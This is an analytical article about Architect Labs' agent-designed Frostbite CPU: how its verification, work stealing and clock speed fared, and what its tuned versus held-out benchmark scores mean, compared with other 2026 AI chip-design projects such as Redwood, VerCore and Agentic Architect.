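An agent can use Arcmodel to find a 2% gain even though the model can be wrong by 5%, as long as the error is the same before and after the change. If Arcmodel's figure is 5% too high for both versions, the error cancels out when the agent compares them. The error doesn't cancel when a change shifts work from a part of the chip that the model describes well to a part that it describes badly. For changes like that, the agent has to rely on the power measurement on the circuit.

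### Checking the circuit against the model

An agent can write RTL that looks reasonable but is wrong in a rare case, so engineers compare it with a reference model. For most processors, they can do this after each instruction, when both versions should have the same values in the same places. This is harder for Frostbite because several tiles rewrite the graph at once, and the circuit may do the rewrites in a different order from the model. The order changes neither the final graph nor the total number of rewrites, so a checker could run both versions to the end and compare the graphs and totals. It would have to compare how the nodes are connected, since the same graph may be stored at different memory addresses. It isn't clear from the reports whether Architect Labs checked Frostbite this way.

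Tests can still miss a lot. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. In an MIT doctoral thesis, Bourgeat (2022) points out that a passed test shows that one scenario works, which is only a weak guarantee for the whole design.

Formal verification replaces the tests with a proof. A course exercise from MIT starts with an implementation that may contain bugs and a clear specification of what the hardware should do. The proof must show that the two agree for every possible input. Bourgeat's thesis distinguishes two ways of doing this. In the more automatic one, an engineer writes down properties that must always hold, such as "two tiles never own the same node", and software checks them by solving a large set of true-or-false equations. In the other, which the thesis develops, the engineer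 uses a proof assistant, a program that accepts only valid steps, to write out the argument for why the design is correct.

The automatic kind has a good record in industry. Cadence describes a project in which one of the best engineers took on an especially difficult block and found an unusual number of bugs. The engineer had written properties instead of a testbench, though colleagues had credited a talent for writing tests.

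ITBear reports that Frostbite's ASL specifications can be converted into the language of Lean, a proof assistant popular among mathematicians, so that a machine can check them. ITBear doesn't explain what Architect Labs proved there. The proofs might show that the specification has some desirable property, for example that it never loses a piece of work, or that the RTL does exactly what the specification requires. The second kind of proof is much more valuable for the finished chip, and usually much more work. ITBear describes machine checking only for the specification, so we can't assume that anyone has proved the whole circuit correct.

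Even a complete proof that the RTL matches its specification would leave several kinds of mistake untouched:

- **The specification may be wrong or incomplete.** Suppose it requires that no piece of work ever runs twice, but forgets to require that each piece runs at all. A chip that does nothing meets the requirement perfectly.
- **The chip may use too much power.** A tile that spends its idle time repeatedly looking for work can give all the right answers and still waste a lot of energy.
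- **Signals may arrive too late.** RTL treats each clock tick as an ideal moment at which every new value is ready. Whether that holds in the real chip depends on the length of its wires.

The test programs offer some protection against the first problem. If a wrong specification makes quicksort return an unsorted list, anyone can see the error, even if the circuit matches the specification. This protection matters more when the same agents write both the specification and the RTL, because both could then contain the same misunderstanding.

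### Work stealing, a feature nobody asked for

The best-known change from this process lets tiles share work. According to PC Format's *AI zaprojektowało zupełnie nowy procesor* (2026), a tile does its own work first. If it runs out, it can take some from a neighbouring tile, and if the neighbours have none to spare, it can go inactive to save power. Each tile follows this rule by itself, so the chip doesn't need a central scheduler.

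TechSpot reports that nobody had asked for this feature, and ITBear says that human designers had not explicitly specified it. But the idea is familiar in software, where it is called work stealing. Cilk, a version of C for parallel programs that MIT developed in the 1990s, relied on it, and the standard tools for parallel work in Java and Go use it today. Robert Blumofe and Charles Leiserson proved in the same decade that if idle processors steal work from others at random, the expected running time stays within a constant factor of the best possible. Their result doesn't apply directly to Frostbite, because its tiles take work only from their neighbours.

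Agents that had read the research on parallel computing would very likely have come across work stealing. They also had a good reason to try it, because their search set included recursive programs such as the queens puzzle, in which some branches are much longer than others. The agents deserve credit for recognising that a known technique would help and for fitting it into the hardware without a person suggesting it. Any novelty is in how the circuits implement it. Architect Labs mentions "novel hardware implementations" among the things that surprised it, and hardware might well reduce the overhead of stealing enough to make it worthwhile for very small tasks.

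The reports don't describe how this change went through the loop, so this account is a reconstruction with invented numbers. An agent notices in Arcmodel that one of the four tiles in a quad is busy long after the others have finished. That tile has 70 pieces of work, and the other three have 10 each. Each piece takes one step, so the run lasts 70 steps, and three tiles are idle for 60 of them. The agent proposes that idle tiles take work from busy ones, and that tiles power down when no work is available.

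In its worktree, the agent first writes the rule in ASL. The rule has to specify exactly what happens while a piece of work moves from one tile to another. The important property is that every piece is always in exactly one place: waiting in a tile, moving between two tiles, running, or finished. To prove this, it's enough to show that it holds at the start and that no single action can break it. Starting a transfer takes a piece out of one tile's queue and puts it in transit. Completing the transfer takes it out of transit and puts it in another tile's queue. Running a piece may create new ones, each of which starts in one queue. Since none of these actions duplicates or loses a piece, the property holds for runs of any length.

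A design that passes this proof could still hang. Suppose all four tiles have empty queues and power down while the last piece of work is in transit. If nothing wakes the receiving tile when the piece arrives, the program never finishes. No work is lost or duplicated, so the property still holds. The agent needs to prove a second property, that any work in transit eventually runs.

Next, the agent tests the change on the fast model. Suppose a tile needs one extra step for each piece of work it receives. The quad finishes soonest if it moves 36 pieces. The busy tile then runs 34, and the other three together spend 30 steps on their own work and 72 on the pieces they took, or 34 steps each. The run now takes 34 steps instead of 70.

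The company cares most about energy, so the agent has to count that too. Suppose running a piece uses one unit of energy, moving a piece uses another, and each tile uses half a unit per step while it is awake. The cache, the network and other shared parts use 3 units per step until the whole run ends.

| Design | Steps | Energy per run | Runs per unit of energy, relative to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
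| Neither feature | 70 | 450 | 1.00 |
| Power-down only | 70 | 360 | 1.25 |
| Work stealing only | 34 | 306 | 1.47 |
| Both | 34 | 306 | 1.47 |

Work stealing is more efficient here because it lets the shared parts switch off sooner. If those parts used less than 1.5 units per step, powering down the idle tiles without stealing would be more efficient, even though the program would take twice as long. A change that makes the chip faster can therefore make it less efficient, depending on how much the shared parts use, which the agents can learn only by measuring the circuit.

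The result also depends on the program. In the biquad filter, each output has to wait for the one before, so idle tiles have little work to take. They would use energy requesting work and get almost none, so powering down is better. That may be why the agents combined the two features.

If the change does well enough on the ten search programs, an agent writes the RTL, compares its behaviour with Arcmodel's and measures the power of the resulting circuit. The project then keeps or rejects the change. ITBear reports that the on-chip network and the scheduler, which move data and share out work, account for 26% of the finished Frostbite chip's energy use, averaged over 20 programs. That figure covers much more than work stealing.

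### The closing ablations

Architect Labs' timeline ends with ablations. In an ablation, engineers remove one feature from a finished design and rerun the tests to see how much worse the design becomes. Each change had already passed a check when it was added, but a feature that helped early on may be useless by the end because a later change does the same job better.

In the table above, adding power-down to the basic design improves its efficiency by 25%, but removing it from the design with both features changes nothing, because stealing keeps all four tiles busy until the end. An ablation on this program alone would make power-down look worthless, even though it would save a lot of energy on a biquad filter. Engineers therefore have to remove features in combination as well as one at a time, and use a range of programs.

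TechSpot, Faisal, ITBear and PC Format don't report which features the company removed or how the scores changed. Those results could show whether Frostbite's efficiency comes mainly from a few large ideas or from dozens of small ones, and how much work stealing contributes. The contribution of interaction nets would be harder to measure because the rest of the design depends on them. That would require a second chip, designed with equal effort around a different computing model.

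### From 800 to 500 MHz

The last stage turned the circuit into a layout. According to ITBear, all of Frostbite's tiles have the same structure. Engineers can therefore lay out one tile or quad carefully and repeat it across the chip, though the connections between copies need extra work. Agents could help by moving the large blocks, changing the layout tools' settings and rewriting the RTL where signals arrive too late. The reports don't say how much of this the agents did. MLSysBook lists timing, power, layout and signoff among the evidence a design needs at this stage, and conventional tools produce all of it.

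The design reached 800 MHz at synthesis, which gives a signal 1.25 nanoseconds to get from one storage element to the next, and 500 MHz in the final layout, which gives it 2 nanoseconds. The slowest path in a block limits the speed of the whole block, so a single long route can slow it considerably. For example, if the gates on that path take 1 nanosecond in both cases, the wire delay was 0.25 nanoseconds at synthesis and 1 nanosecond in the layout. ITBear says the 800 MHz came from an early synthesis, so later design changes may also explain part of the drop.

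No proof about the RTL could have shown this, and a fast model such as Arcmodel would have shown it only if someone had given it the right clock speed. An estimate from before the physical design was again too optimistic, like the numbers in the 141-page specification.

A slower clock reduces a chip's performance more than its performance per watt. Most of the energy in a chip goes into switching its circuits, and a program needs about the same amount of switching at any clock speed. Most of the extra energy goes to leakage, the current that flows even when nothing switches, because the program now runs 60% longer. If leakage was 10% of the energy at 800 MHz, then for every 100 units of energy the chip used before, it would now use 90 for switching and 16 for leakage, or 106 in total. Its performance would fall by 37.5%, but its performance per watt would fall by only about 6%. The longer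 wires would also use some extra energy. Performance per unit of area would fall by the full 37.5% if the chip stayed the same size. Since Architect Labs had made performance per watt its main goal, it had less reason than most CPU designers to try to recover the lost speed.

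## What the tuned and held-out programs show

The final evaluation tested both the chip and the process Architect Labs used to design it. The chip would do well on both the search set and the held-out set if the agents had found ideas that help programs in general, but it would lose most of its advantage on the held-out set if they had only fitted it to the search set.

Faisal reports that Frostbite delivered 6.02 times the reference core's performance per watt on the search set and 3.83 times on the held-out set. It used about 17% as much energy as the reference core to run a typical search program and 26% as much for a typical held-out one. The performance-per-watt ratio was more than a third lower on the held-out set, but most of the energy saving carried over to programs the agents had never tuned for.

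### How the averages fit together

The headline figure of 4.59 is a geometric mean over all 25 programs. Its logarithm is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the scores, so the means of the two sets are enough to check the overall figure:

exp((10 × ln 6.02 + 15 × ln 3.83) / 25) = exp((17.95 + 20.14) / 25) ≈ 4.59

So the three published figures agree with each other.

Engineers often use geometric means for ratios because the result doesn't depend on which chip they treat as the baseline. If chip A is four times as efficient as chip B on one program and a quarter as efficient on another, the ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is 2.125, which makes A look about twice as efficient. But if we divide B's scores by A's instead, we get 0.25 and 4, and B looks about twice as efficient. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1 whichever chip is the baseline.

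A geometric mean doesn't predict total energy savings. Frostbite's highest score on a single program is 23.12 and its lowest is 1.15, and the geometric mean of those two is 5.16. If each program used one joule on the reference core, Frostbite would need 0.04 joules for the first and 0.87 for the second. The total would be 0.91 joules instead of two, an improvement of only 2.2 times, because the low-scoring program would still use nearly as much energy as before.

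TechSpot objects that the 4.59 average relies on programs the agents used for tuning. The objection is reasonable, since those programs make up 40% of the average, and 3.83 is a better starting point for estimating how Frostbite would do on a new program. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) also points out the smaller lead on the untuned programs.

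### From 23.12 down to 1.15

The highest score, 23.12, is for two-dimensional convolution, and the lowest, 1.15, is for the recursive Fibonacci program. Both programs are in the held-out set. Every score is above 1, so Frostbite was more efficient than the reference core on every program, including the long sequential chains that suit interaction nets least.

Convolution has a large effect on the held-out average. Leaving it out gives

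exp((15 × ln 3.83 − ln 23.12) / 14) ≈ 3.37

| Programs | Number | Mean performance per watt, relative to the reference core |
|---|---|---|
| Search set | 10 | 6.02 |
| Held-out set | 15 | 3.83 |
| Held-out set without convolution | 14 | 3.37 |
| All programs | 25 | 4.59 |
| All programs without convolution | 24 | 4.29 |

Convolution belongs in the results because it is a common task and the company chose it before the final evaluation. But a single program changes the held-out average of 3.83 by about 14%, so the second decimal place doesn't mean much. Without the highest and lowest results, the average is 3.66.

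The Fibonacci score is more surprising than the convolution score, because most of the program's calls can overlap, which should suit a machine built to find parallel work. One possible explanation is that each call does only a comparison, two subtractions and an addition, yet Frostbite has to create and remove graph nodes for it. That overhead may use more energy than the arithmetic. A conventional core can keep the few numbers involved in its registers. If the reference version was in C, the compiler may also have helped, because C compilers often avoid many of the calls by merging several levels of this kind of recursion.

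If this is right, a high score requires parallel work in pieces large enough to outweigh the overhead of managing them. In convolution, each output requires a batch of multiplications and additions and doesn't depend on the other outputs.

### Why the held-out score is lower

Tuning could easily explain the whole gap. The search score is 1.57 times the held-out score, and the agents kept 37 optimisations. If each one helped the search programs just 1.2% more than it helped other programs, the differences would multiply to about 1.57. This could happen without any agent doing anything unreasonable. A change that helps the ten search programs slightly by luck is more likely to pass the checks, so the changes that are kept will tend to score better on those programs than on others.

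The held-out programs could also be harder for this kind of chip. Their categories don't suggest this, since sequential and branching programs make up 30% of the search set and 27% of the held-out set. But a program's category is only a rough guide to its difficulty, as the Fibonacci program shows.

Chance could also account for some of the gap. The held-out scores include 23.12 and 1.15, so their standard deviation would be a factor of about 1.8 even if the other 13 were identical. If the search programs vary as much, randomly splitting 25 such programs into groups of ten and 15 would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in 15. More variation among the other 13 would make such a gap more likely. Architect Labs didn't divide the programs at random, so this estimate is only a rough guide, but it shows that the gap isn't a precise measure of overtuning.

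The company could test these explanations by running all 25 programs on a version of the circuit from before most of the tuning. Suppose that version was twice as efficient as the reference core on the search set. If it was also twice as efficient on the held-out set, the gap opened during tuning. If it was only 1.27 times as efficient on the held-out set, the gap was there from the start and the held-out programs are harder. A result in between would mean that both explanations are partly right.

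This experiment would also show how much the agents' later work achieved. The final score of 3.83 measures the whole design, including the choice of interaction nets, so it can't separate the effect of that choice from the effect of later optimisations. If an early version scored 3 on the held-out programs, most of the gain would have come from the choice of computing model, whereas if it scored 1, most would have come from the later optimisations.

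I suspect tuning accounts for a good part of the gap, because it nearly always does when a search uses only ten examples.

 The size of that part is unknown.

### How different the held-out programs are

Several held-out programs closely resemble programs in the search set. Quicksort is similar to mergesort, and convolution is related to matrix multiplication. Machine-learning software often turns convolution into matrix multiplication to use the same fast routines. An agent that improved matrix multiplication may therefore have improved convolution without knowing it was in the test.

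The five programs that the company added later widen the test by different amounts. Principal component analysis and the LU solve rely heavily on the same multiply-and-add work as matrix multiplication, and finite element analysis often uses sparse matrices, which are also in the search set. The Kalman filter and LZ4 decompression differ more from the search set. A Kalman filter does a long chain of small matrix calculations, with parallel work within each step but little between steps. LZ4 rebuilds a file by copying earlier parts of it, and the compressed data determine where each copy starts and how long it is. Good scores on those two would be better evidence of general ability than another good score on a matrix program.

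The held-out programs were familiar ones. Quicksort and Fibonacci are in many textbooks, and any AI model that can design a CPU has learned them. But the agents could not test a change on these programs and keep it because it raised the score. Preventing this is the main protection a held-out set offers. If the company uses the results to improve Frostbite, the 15 programs become part of the tuning, and the next version will need new ones.

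### One quad against one core

The comparison is between one Frostbite quad and one conventional core. The quad takes up 0.792 square millimetres, about 12% less than the core's 0.895. The full design has four quads, and these results don't show how well they work together or how much energy it takes to move data between them.

Architect Labs describes the reference core as a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU". "Silicon-proven" means the design has worked as a manufactured chip. "Superscalar" means the core can start more than one instruction per clock cycle. This one is dual-issue, so it can start two. It is also in-order, so when one instruction has to wait for data, the ones after it wait too.

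The description is accurate, but many readers will picture something more powerful. Intel's first Pentium, from 1993, was also a dual-issue, in-order superscalar processor. The main cores in today's laptops and servers start more instructions per cycle and run them out of order. In *What about non-reclaimable performance losses?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, anton (2025) compares the two approaches on a set of benchmarks for Gforth, a version of the programming language Forth. The best in-order design completed a median of about 0.9 instructions per cycle, and the best out-of-order design completed almost 4. Gforth is unusual software, so the ratio would be different for other programs.

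TechSpot calls the reference core modest and compares it to the small cores that phones use for light background tasks. That is a good reason not to read 4.59 as a win over the fastest CPUs, but it is a weaker objection to the efficiency result, because phone makers use small cores for those tasks to save energy. A large out-of-order core finishes sooner but usually uses more energy per instruction. Frostbite's lead over such a core in performance per watt could be smaller or larger than 4.59, while its lead in speed would almost certainly be smaller.

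Architect Labs plans to compare Frostbite with a wider range of CPUs, which would settle this. It says it can't name the current reference core for legal reasons. That is plausible, since licences for chip designs and design tools often restrict what customers may publish, but it prevents outsiders from repeating half of the comparison. Using open-source RISC-V cores, such as the dual-issue CVA6S+ and the out-of-order XuanTie C910, would avoid the problem because anyone could check their results.

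### The speed and power behind the ratios

The company also reports 8.77 times the reference core's performance per unit of area, a figure that PC Format repeats. Together with the two areas, this is enough to estimate how fast the quad is and how much power it draws:

speed: 8.77 × 0.792 / 0.895 ≈ 7.8 times the reference core
power: 7.8 / 4.59 ≈ 1.7 times the reference core

These two results are inferences, not published measurements. They depend on the assumption that the company used those areas to calculate the 8.77 and averaged it over the same 25 programs in the same way. Dividing one average by the other is valid because both are geometric means, but with ordinary averages it could give the wrong answer.

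If the estimate is right, Frostbite's efficiency comes from its speed. The quad draws more power than the core but finishes so much sooner that it uses less energy overall. A phone or sensor with a strict power limit might have to run the quad more slowly or switch off some tiles.

Some of the speed comes from comparing four tiles with one core. Four reference cores could run a parallel program up to four times as fast as one, but they would also use about four times the power and area, so their performance per watt and per area would hardly change. The number of units therefore affects the two published ratios much less than it affects the inferred speed.

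A 7.8-fold speedup from four tiles means that each tile does nearly twice as much work per second as the whole reference core. Whether that is plausible depends on the clock speeds. If both chips run at 500 MHz, a tile has to do about twice as much per cycle, which is believable if one rewrite replaces several instructions. If the reference core runs at 1.5 GHz, the figure rises to almost six times as much per cycle, which is much harder to believe. Faisal and TechSpot don't give the reference core's clock speed.

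Clock speed also affects the efficiency comparison. A chip usually needs a higher voltage to run faster, and the energy needed to switch a circuit grows with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 20% cuts that energy by 36%. A reference core running near its top speed would therefore look less efficient than the same core at a lower speed and voltage. The fairest comparison would show both chips at several speeds.

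### What outside tests could settle

All these results are pre-silicon. According to Faisal, the company says it would need several tape-out loops to compare its figures with real silicon, and it plans to carry them out. In each loop, a factory makes the chip, engineers measure it and the team corrects its models. The first loop would show how far off the estimates were, and the second would show whether the corrected models can predict a new chip's measurements.

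If a real Frostbite chip drew 30% more power than the simulations predict, and the reference core's figures were right, the average held-out score would fall from 3.83 to 2.95, which would still be a large advantage. But the Fibonacci score would fall from 1.15 to 0.88, so Frostbite would no longer beat the reference core on every program.

The planned FPGA playground should be ready sooner than a manufactured chip, and it would let outsiders run programs that neither the agents nor the company chose. It would also make larger programs practical, such as the SPLASH-2 routines at full size. At 50 MHz, an FPGA could run 500 million clock cycles in ten seconds, which would take a slow simulator hours.

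An FPGA test can't confirm the performance per watt, however. The FPGA's programmable parts use far more energy than the fixed circuits of a 7-nanometre chip, so its power draw is a poor guide to Frostbite's. The test can show whether programs give the right answers and how many cycles they take, although the cycle counts depend on how well the FPGA's memory imitates the real system's.

Architect Labs also plans to release the RTL and the instruction set. Other engineers could use the RTL to synthesise the design, estimate its power with their own tools and put an open core through the same process. They could use the instruction set to write their own compilers and find out whether a program such as Fibonacci scores badly because of the chip or because of the code the current compiler produces.

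## What people supplied in other AI chip-design projects

Frostbite is one of several chip designs that companies and researchers credited largely to AI in 2026. People's contributions are easier to see in some of the other projects, because the original instructions or a technical paper are public.

### Redwood and its two architects

The project most similar to Frostbite is Architect Labs' own Redwood. The company's AI system built it in under two weeks from a specification by two architects. Redwood is an accelerator, a chip for one kind of work. It runs AI models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power, using a grid of units for matrix and vector arithmetic. According to the abstract of the company's technical paper, *Redwood* (2026), there was "no human intervention below the specification". The AI system generated a performance model, the RTL, the tests, formal proofs,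 the firmware that controls the chip, and the small programs that do its main calculations.

How much the architects contributed depends on how detailed their specification was. A list of AI models and a power limit would have left most of the architecture undecided, while a description of each compute unit and how the units exchange data would have settled much of the design before the AI system started. Architect Labs calls it "the architectural specification", which suggests that it covered the chip's structure as well as its purpose.

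The company reports that every block reached more than 95% code coverage and functional coverage. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercise. Functional coverage is the share of a list of situations, such as a full queue receiving another request, that the tests produce. A block can score well on both and still be wrong. For example, a test that feeds 2 and 2 into an adder will get 4 even if the circuit multiplies by mistake. The AI system also generated Redwood's test environments, so a situation it overlooked in the design could easily be missing from the list too.

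The FPGA version is better evidence. Redwood Nano, a low-power variant, runs language models such as Llama and Qwen at 250 MHz. The company demonstrated it live at the Design Automation Conference, the chip-design industry's main trade event. An hour at that speed covers 900 billion clock cycles, far more than a circuit simulation could. A serious error in the arithmetic or data movement would probably turn the model's output into nonsense, so sensible output shows that a large part of the design works.

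Redwood's efficiency figures are less certain because they describe a chip that doesn't exist yet. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, sums this up as "a prototype and a projection". Architect Labs took measurements from the FPGA, projected them onto a Samsung 8-nanometre process, and compared the result with a real Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. The projected chip had 1.75 times the throughput at 1.9 times lower power, or 3.4 times the performance per watt, allowing for rounding. Redwood should have an advantage in this comparison because it was built for one narrow job and the Jetson is a more flexible product.

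### Verkor's CPU from 219 words

Verkor.io, another startup, published the instructions it gave its agent. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the agent built VerCore, a RISC-V processor core, in 12 hours from a 219-word document.

Those 219 words specified the RISC-V base instruction set with multiplication, and a five-stage pipeline that starts one instruction at a time, in order. They also specified the connections to the caches, how to build the registers, and how early in each clock cycle signals had to arrive. The agent was to aim for 1.6 GHz and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors, while averaging at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction.

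Without the last requirement, the agent sometimes built a processor that handled branches much more slowly. It didn't supply the requirement itself, even though an experienced designer would have considered it obvious. When the specification included the requirement, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and kept working until the design met the target. Krishna and colleagues concluded that people have to write such specifications tightly and in measurable terms.

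Verkor also gave the agent the RISC-V manuals, the standard compiler tools and Spike, a program that imitates a RISC-V processor. The word count doesn't include these, though people had spent years writing and correcting them. Spike was especially valuable because it gave the agent the right answer for any test program, from a source the agent hadn't written.

The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it, then built the parts of the processor and tested each one. Next it ran whole programs on the circuit and on Spike and compared every value written to a register. In one early run, the program jumped over several instructions. The circuit had already fetched one of them and failed to discard it, so its next write went to register x5, while Spike's went to x2. The agent traced the signals back to the faulty logic and wrote a report with a proposed fix.

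Once the test programs passed, the agent worked on speed. It built some versions that lost one cycle whenever the program took a branch and others that lost two, and carried the variants through to a layout. If one instruction in five is a taken branch and nothing else causes a delay, the two kinds need 1.2 and 1.4 cycles per instruction, so the two-cycle version would need a clock about 17% faster to match the one-cycle version. But the one-cycle version has more logic to get through in each cycle, so a designer has to measure the clock speed to be sure which is better. The agent found that the one-cycle version could run fast enough, and arrived at much the same solution as the original MIPS processors of the 1980s.

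The final core runs at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% short of the target, and scores 3,261 on CoreMark, about the same as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. Verkor used ASAP7, a realistic 7-nanometre process that researchers invented for teaching and experiments. No factory offers it, so manufacturing the chip would require a new layout. daily.dev reports that Verkor had tested the core only in simulation and planned to demonstrate it on an FPGA.

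VerCore is also far smaller than Frostbite. A Frostbite quad, including its caches, covers 0.792 square millimetres, about 280 times the area of VerCore, which covers about 0.0028 without caches.

Some people in the industry objected that the AI models behind the agent had probably seen open-source RISC-V cores in training, which would make the task easier. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor's follow-up, acknowledges the point and describes a less familiar task. A newer version of the agent spent about 80 hours building an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data that a language model keeps while it generates text. Far fewer public designs exist for such an accelerator than for a five-stage RISC-V core. The objection also applies less to Frostbite, since few interaction-net processors exist to copy.

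Krishna and colleagues list several weaknesses of the original agent. It sometimes treated hardware code as if it ran line by line, and once assumed that fewer dependent lines would make a faster circuit. When a version missed its speed target, the agent tried to restructure the whole pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. The timing tools exposed these mistakes, but the detours took time and computing power. The agent could also find and fix problems in a much larger 13-stage, out-of-order processor, but the team says that getting good results on such designs requires architects who know the field to operate it. This conclusion is convenient for Verkor, whose customers employ such architects, but the examples support it.

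### Searching within limits: Agentic Architect

Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Architect*, took on a narrower task. Their system improves one component of a conventional CPU at a time, and the rest of the processor stays the same. They tried it on three components:

- A **prefetcher** guesses which data a program will need and fetches it early.
- A **cache replacement policy** decides what to throw out when the cache is full.
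- A **branch predictor** guesses which way the program will go at each branch.

People choose an existing design as the starting point, or seed, along with the goal, the limits on area and power, the programs for tuning, and the prompt. A language model, Claude Opus 5 in these experiments, rewrites the component's code. Software estimates the new version's area and rejects it if it is too large. Otherwise, a simulator called ChampSim runs it on traces, which are recordings of real programs. The model receives the score and some diagnostics before the next attempt. Each search tries 100 candidates.

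| Component | Seed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level cache prefetcher | AMPM | MLOP, the best published rival tested | 4.9% faster on one core, 6.7% on four |
| Second-level cache prefetcher | PC-Stride | SPP+PPF, the best published rival tested | 2.6% faster on one core, 2.0% on four |
| Cache replacement | LRU, which discards whatever has gone unused longest | Mockingjay, the best published rival tested | 1.4% faster on one core, 1.7% on four |
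| Branch predictor | TAGE-SC-L | Its own seed | 2.4% slower, with an 89% smaller predictor and 4.6% less processor power |

These gains are much smaller than Frostbite's 4.59, but they were measured against some of the best designs that specialists have published, and each search changed only a small part of the processor.

The researchers' choice of goal determined whether the new branch predictor counted as an improvement. They asked for speed per watt and told the model to concentrate on saving area and power, because the seed was already very accurate. The new predictor has 97.62% of the seed's speed and uses 95.38% of its power, so its speed per watt is 2.4% higher (0.9762 ÷ 0.9538 ≈ 1.024). On speed alone, it would have been worse than the seed.

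People also stepped in between searches. When the team started from LRU, the searches kept rediscovering the central idea of Mockingjay, which ranks data by how soon the program will use it again. The searches would probably have continued to do so if the researchers hadn't banned that idea in the prompt. After the ban, the model developed a policy that ranks data by how much a future miss would delay the program, and this became the best replacement design overall.

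The team removed one program from the tuning set because it was highly sensitive to cache replacement in short simulations but not in longer ones. Frostbite's shrunken test programs could cause a similar problem.

Mockingjay served as a control in the held-out tests, because nobody had tuned it in this experiment. On one core, it was 5.9% faster than LRU on the 58 tuning traces but only 1.7% faster on the 155 held-out traces. Most of that drop therefore probably comes from harder traces, though part of it may be because Mockingjay's designers had some of the same familiar benchmarks in mind. The speedup of the AI-designed policy that started from LRU fell much less, from 4.9% to 4.0%. Frostbite's held-out tests had no such control, but an early version of Frostbite could have provided one.

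The study uses 213 traces from 57 programs, so some held-out traces probably come from programs that were also in the tuning set. The 45 traces from Google's data centres are a stronger test because the team kept that whole collection out of the search. On those traces, the second-level prefetcher beat its best rival by 3.2% on one core and 2.6% on four cores.

Kypriotis and colleagues say the search mostly found new combinations of known mechanisms, along with a few new signals for making decisions. Frostbite's work stealing is similar. None of the components has become a circuit yet. The area estimates cover only the memory tables each candidate declares, so a design with complicated logic might turn out larger than estimated.

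*ArchAgent* (2026), which also used AI to search for cache policies, needed more human checking. Its team had to guard against code that was thousands of lines long and hard to understand. A simple program could discard candidates that were too long, but the team couldn't write such a rule for every constraint, so people still had to do significant work to make sure the designs complied.

### Circuits that reached a factory

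OpenAI has gone furthest towards working hardware. It announced its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chipmaker Broadcom in June 2026, and said that the project took nine months from design to production and that its models had sped up the work. OpenAI later wrote in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on the same day as the Frostbite announcement, that its engineers used the models to develop the chip. The engineers therefore ran the project themselves and used AI to improve parts of it.

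The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) reports that the models redesigned arithmetic circuits, including a multiplier that became about 15% smaller and took one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that such changes cut the area of the logic gates by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. The reduction for the whole chip is smaller. For example, if the vector unit's gates took up a tenth of the chip, cutting their area by 13% would shrink the chip by 1.3%.

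凤凰网 reports that tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the smaller circuits work, but they can't directly measure the area saved, because nobody made a second chip with the original circuits. The 13% and 10% must therefore come from comparing two designs in software, which is a routine and fairly reliable calculation.

OpenAI also worked with AMD, whose designs for its main graphics chip were already highly optimised. The models rewrote the RTL of important blocks and improved measures of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this amounted to a year's normal progress in under five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for future versions. That decision is good evidence that the changes are useful, because AMD would bear the cost if they failed.

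*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a much smaller project that also got as far as a factory. One person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents that built a system from application software down to a chip. They went from empty code repositories to a design on a shared manufacturing run in five weeks. But the chip puts into practice a line of work that began forty years earlier and includes a theorem from 1990, so people contributed much more than five weeks of supervision.

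### One loop for all the projects

The cover of Janapa Reddi's book shows AI-assisted design as a loop with four parts. People set a goal, agents explore designs using tools, tests supply evidence, and someone or something decides whether to accept a design, reject it or escalate it. Escalating can mean moving a promising design from a quick estimate to a slower, more accurate simulation. The table describes the main projects in these terms and shows how far each one got.

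| Project | Human goal | Agent synthesis | System evidence | Decision | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | An efficient, novel general-purpose CPU; 25 test programs | Computing model, instruction set, circuits and layout | Fast models, circuit simulation, held-out programs | Every change had to pass checks; the team deleted the first specification | 7-nanometre layout |
| Redwood | A chip specification by two architects | Circuits, tests, proofs and software | Coverage, formal proofs, AI models running on an FPGA | The AI system worked alone below the specification | FPGA |
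| VerCore | 219 words of requirements; an existing instruction set | Pipeline details, circuits, tests and layout | Comparison with Spike, CoreMark, timing reports | The agent chose between versions; people ended the run | Layout for a research process |
| Agentic Architect | Seed, goal, limits, tuning programs and prompt | Code for one component at a time | Simulation, area and power models, held-out traces | Software rejected and ranked candidates; people changed the rules between searches | Simulation |
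| Jalapeño | A custom AI chip | Smaller arithmetic circuits | Design estimates, tests of the real chip | OpenAI put the changes into its chip | Manufactured chip |
| AMD's graphics chip | Better versions of existing blocks | Rewritten RTL | Measures of power, performance and area | AMD chose which changes to use | Some changes sent for manufacture |

Frostbite's agents had the most freedom at the start, when they chose even the computing model. In other projects, Redwood's architects specified the chip, Verkor's document fixed the instruction set and pipeline, and Kypriotis and colleagues gave the model a finished component to improve.

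OpenAI's models have helped design chips that reached a factory, but people had already decided almost everything about those chips except the details of the circuits. This doesn't show that AI needs that much direction to produce a working chip, because manufacturing is expensive and a company can more easily justify it for a slightly better version of a product it was going to make anyway. Frostbite is also very new, so there has been little time to manufacture it.

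The projects also differ in what they check their designs against. VerCore had to agree with Spike, which other people had written for other purposes. An improved AMD block can be compared with the block it replaces. Frostbite's circuits had to agree with a model that, according to ITBear, the agents themselves had written. Vine's existing software could serve as a partly independent check, in addition to the test programs.

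### Limits of the comparison

Nearly all of these accounts come from the people who built the systems. Architect Labs and Verkor sell AI chip design, so they benefit when people's contribution looks small. They also choose which projects to announce. If an agent fails at nine chips and succeeds at a tenth, a report on the tenth can be accurate and still mislead readers about how much help the agent usually needs.

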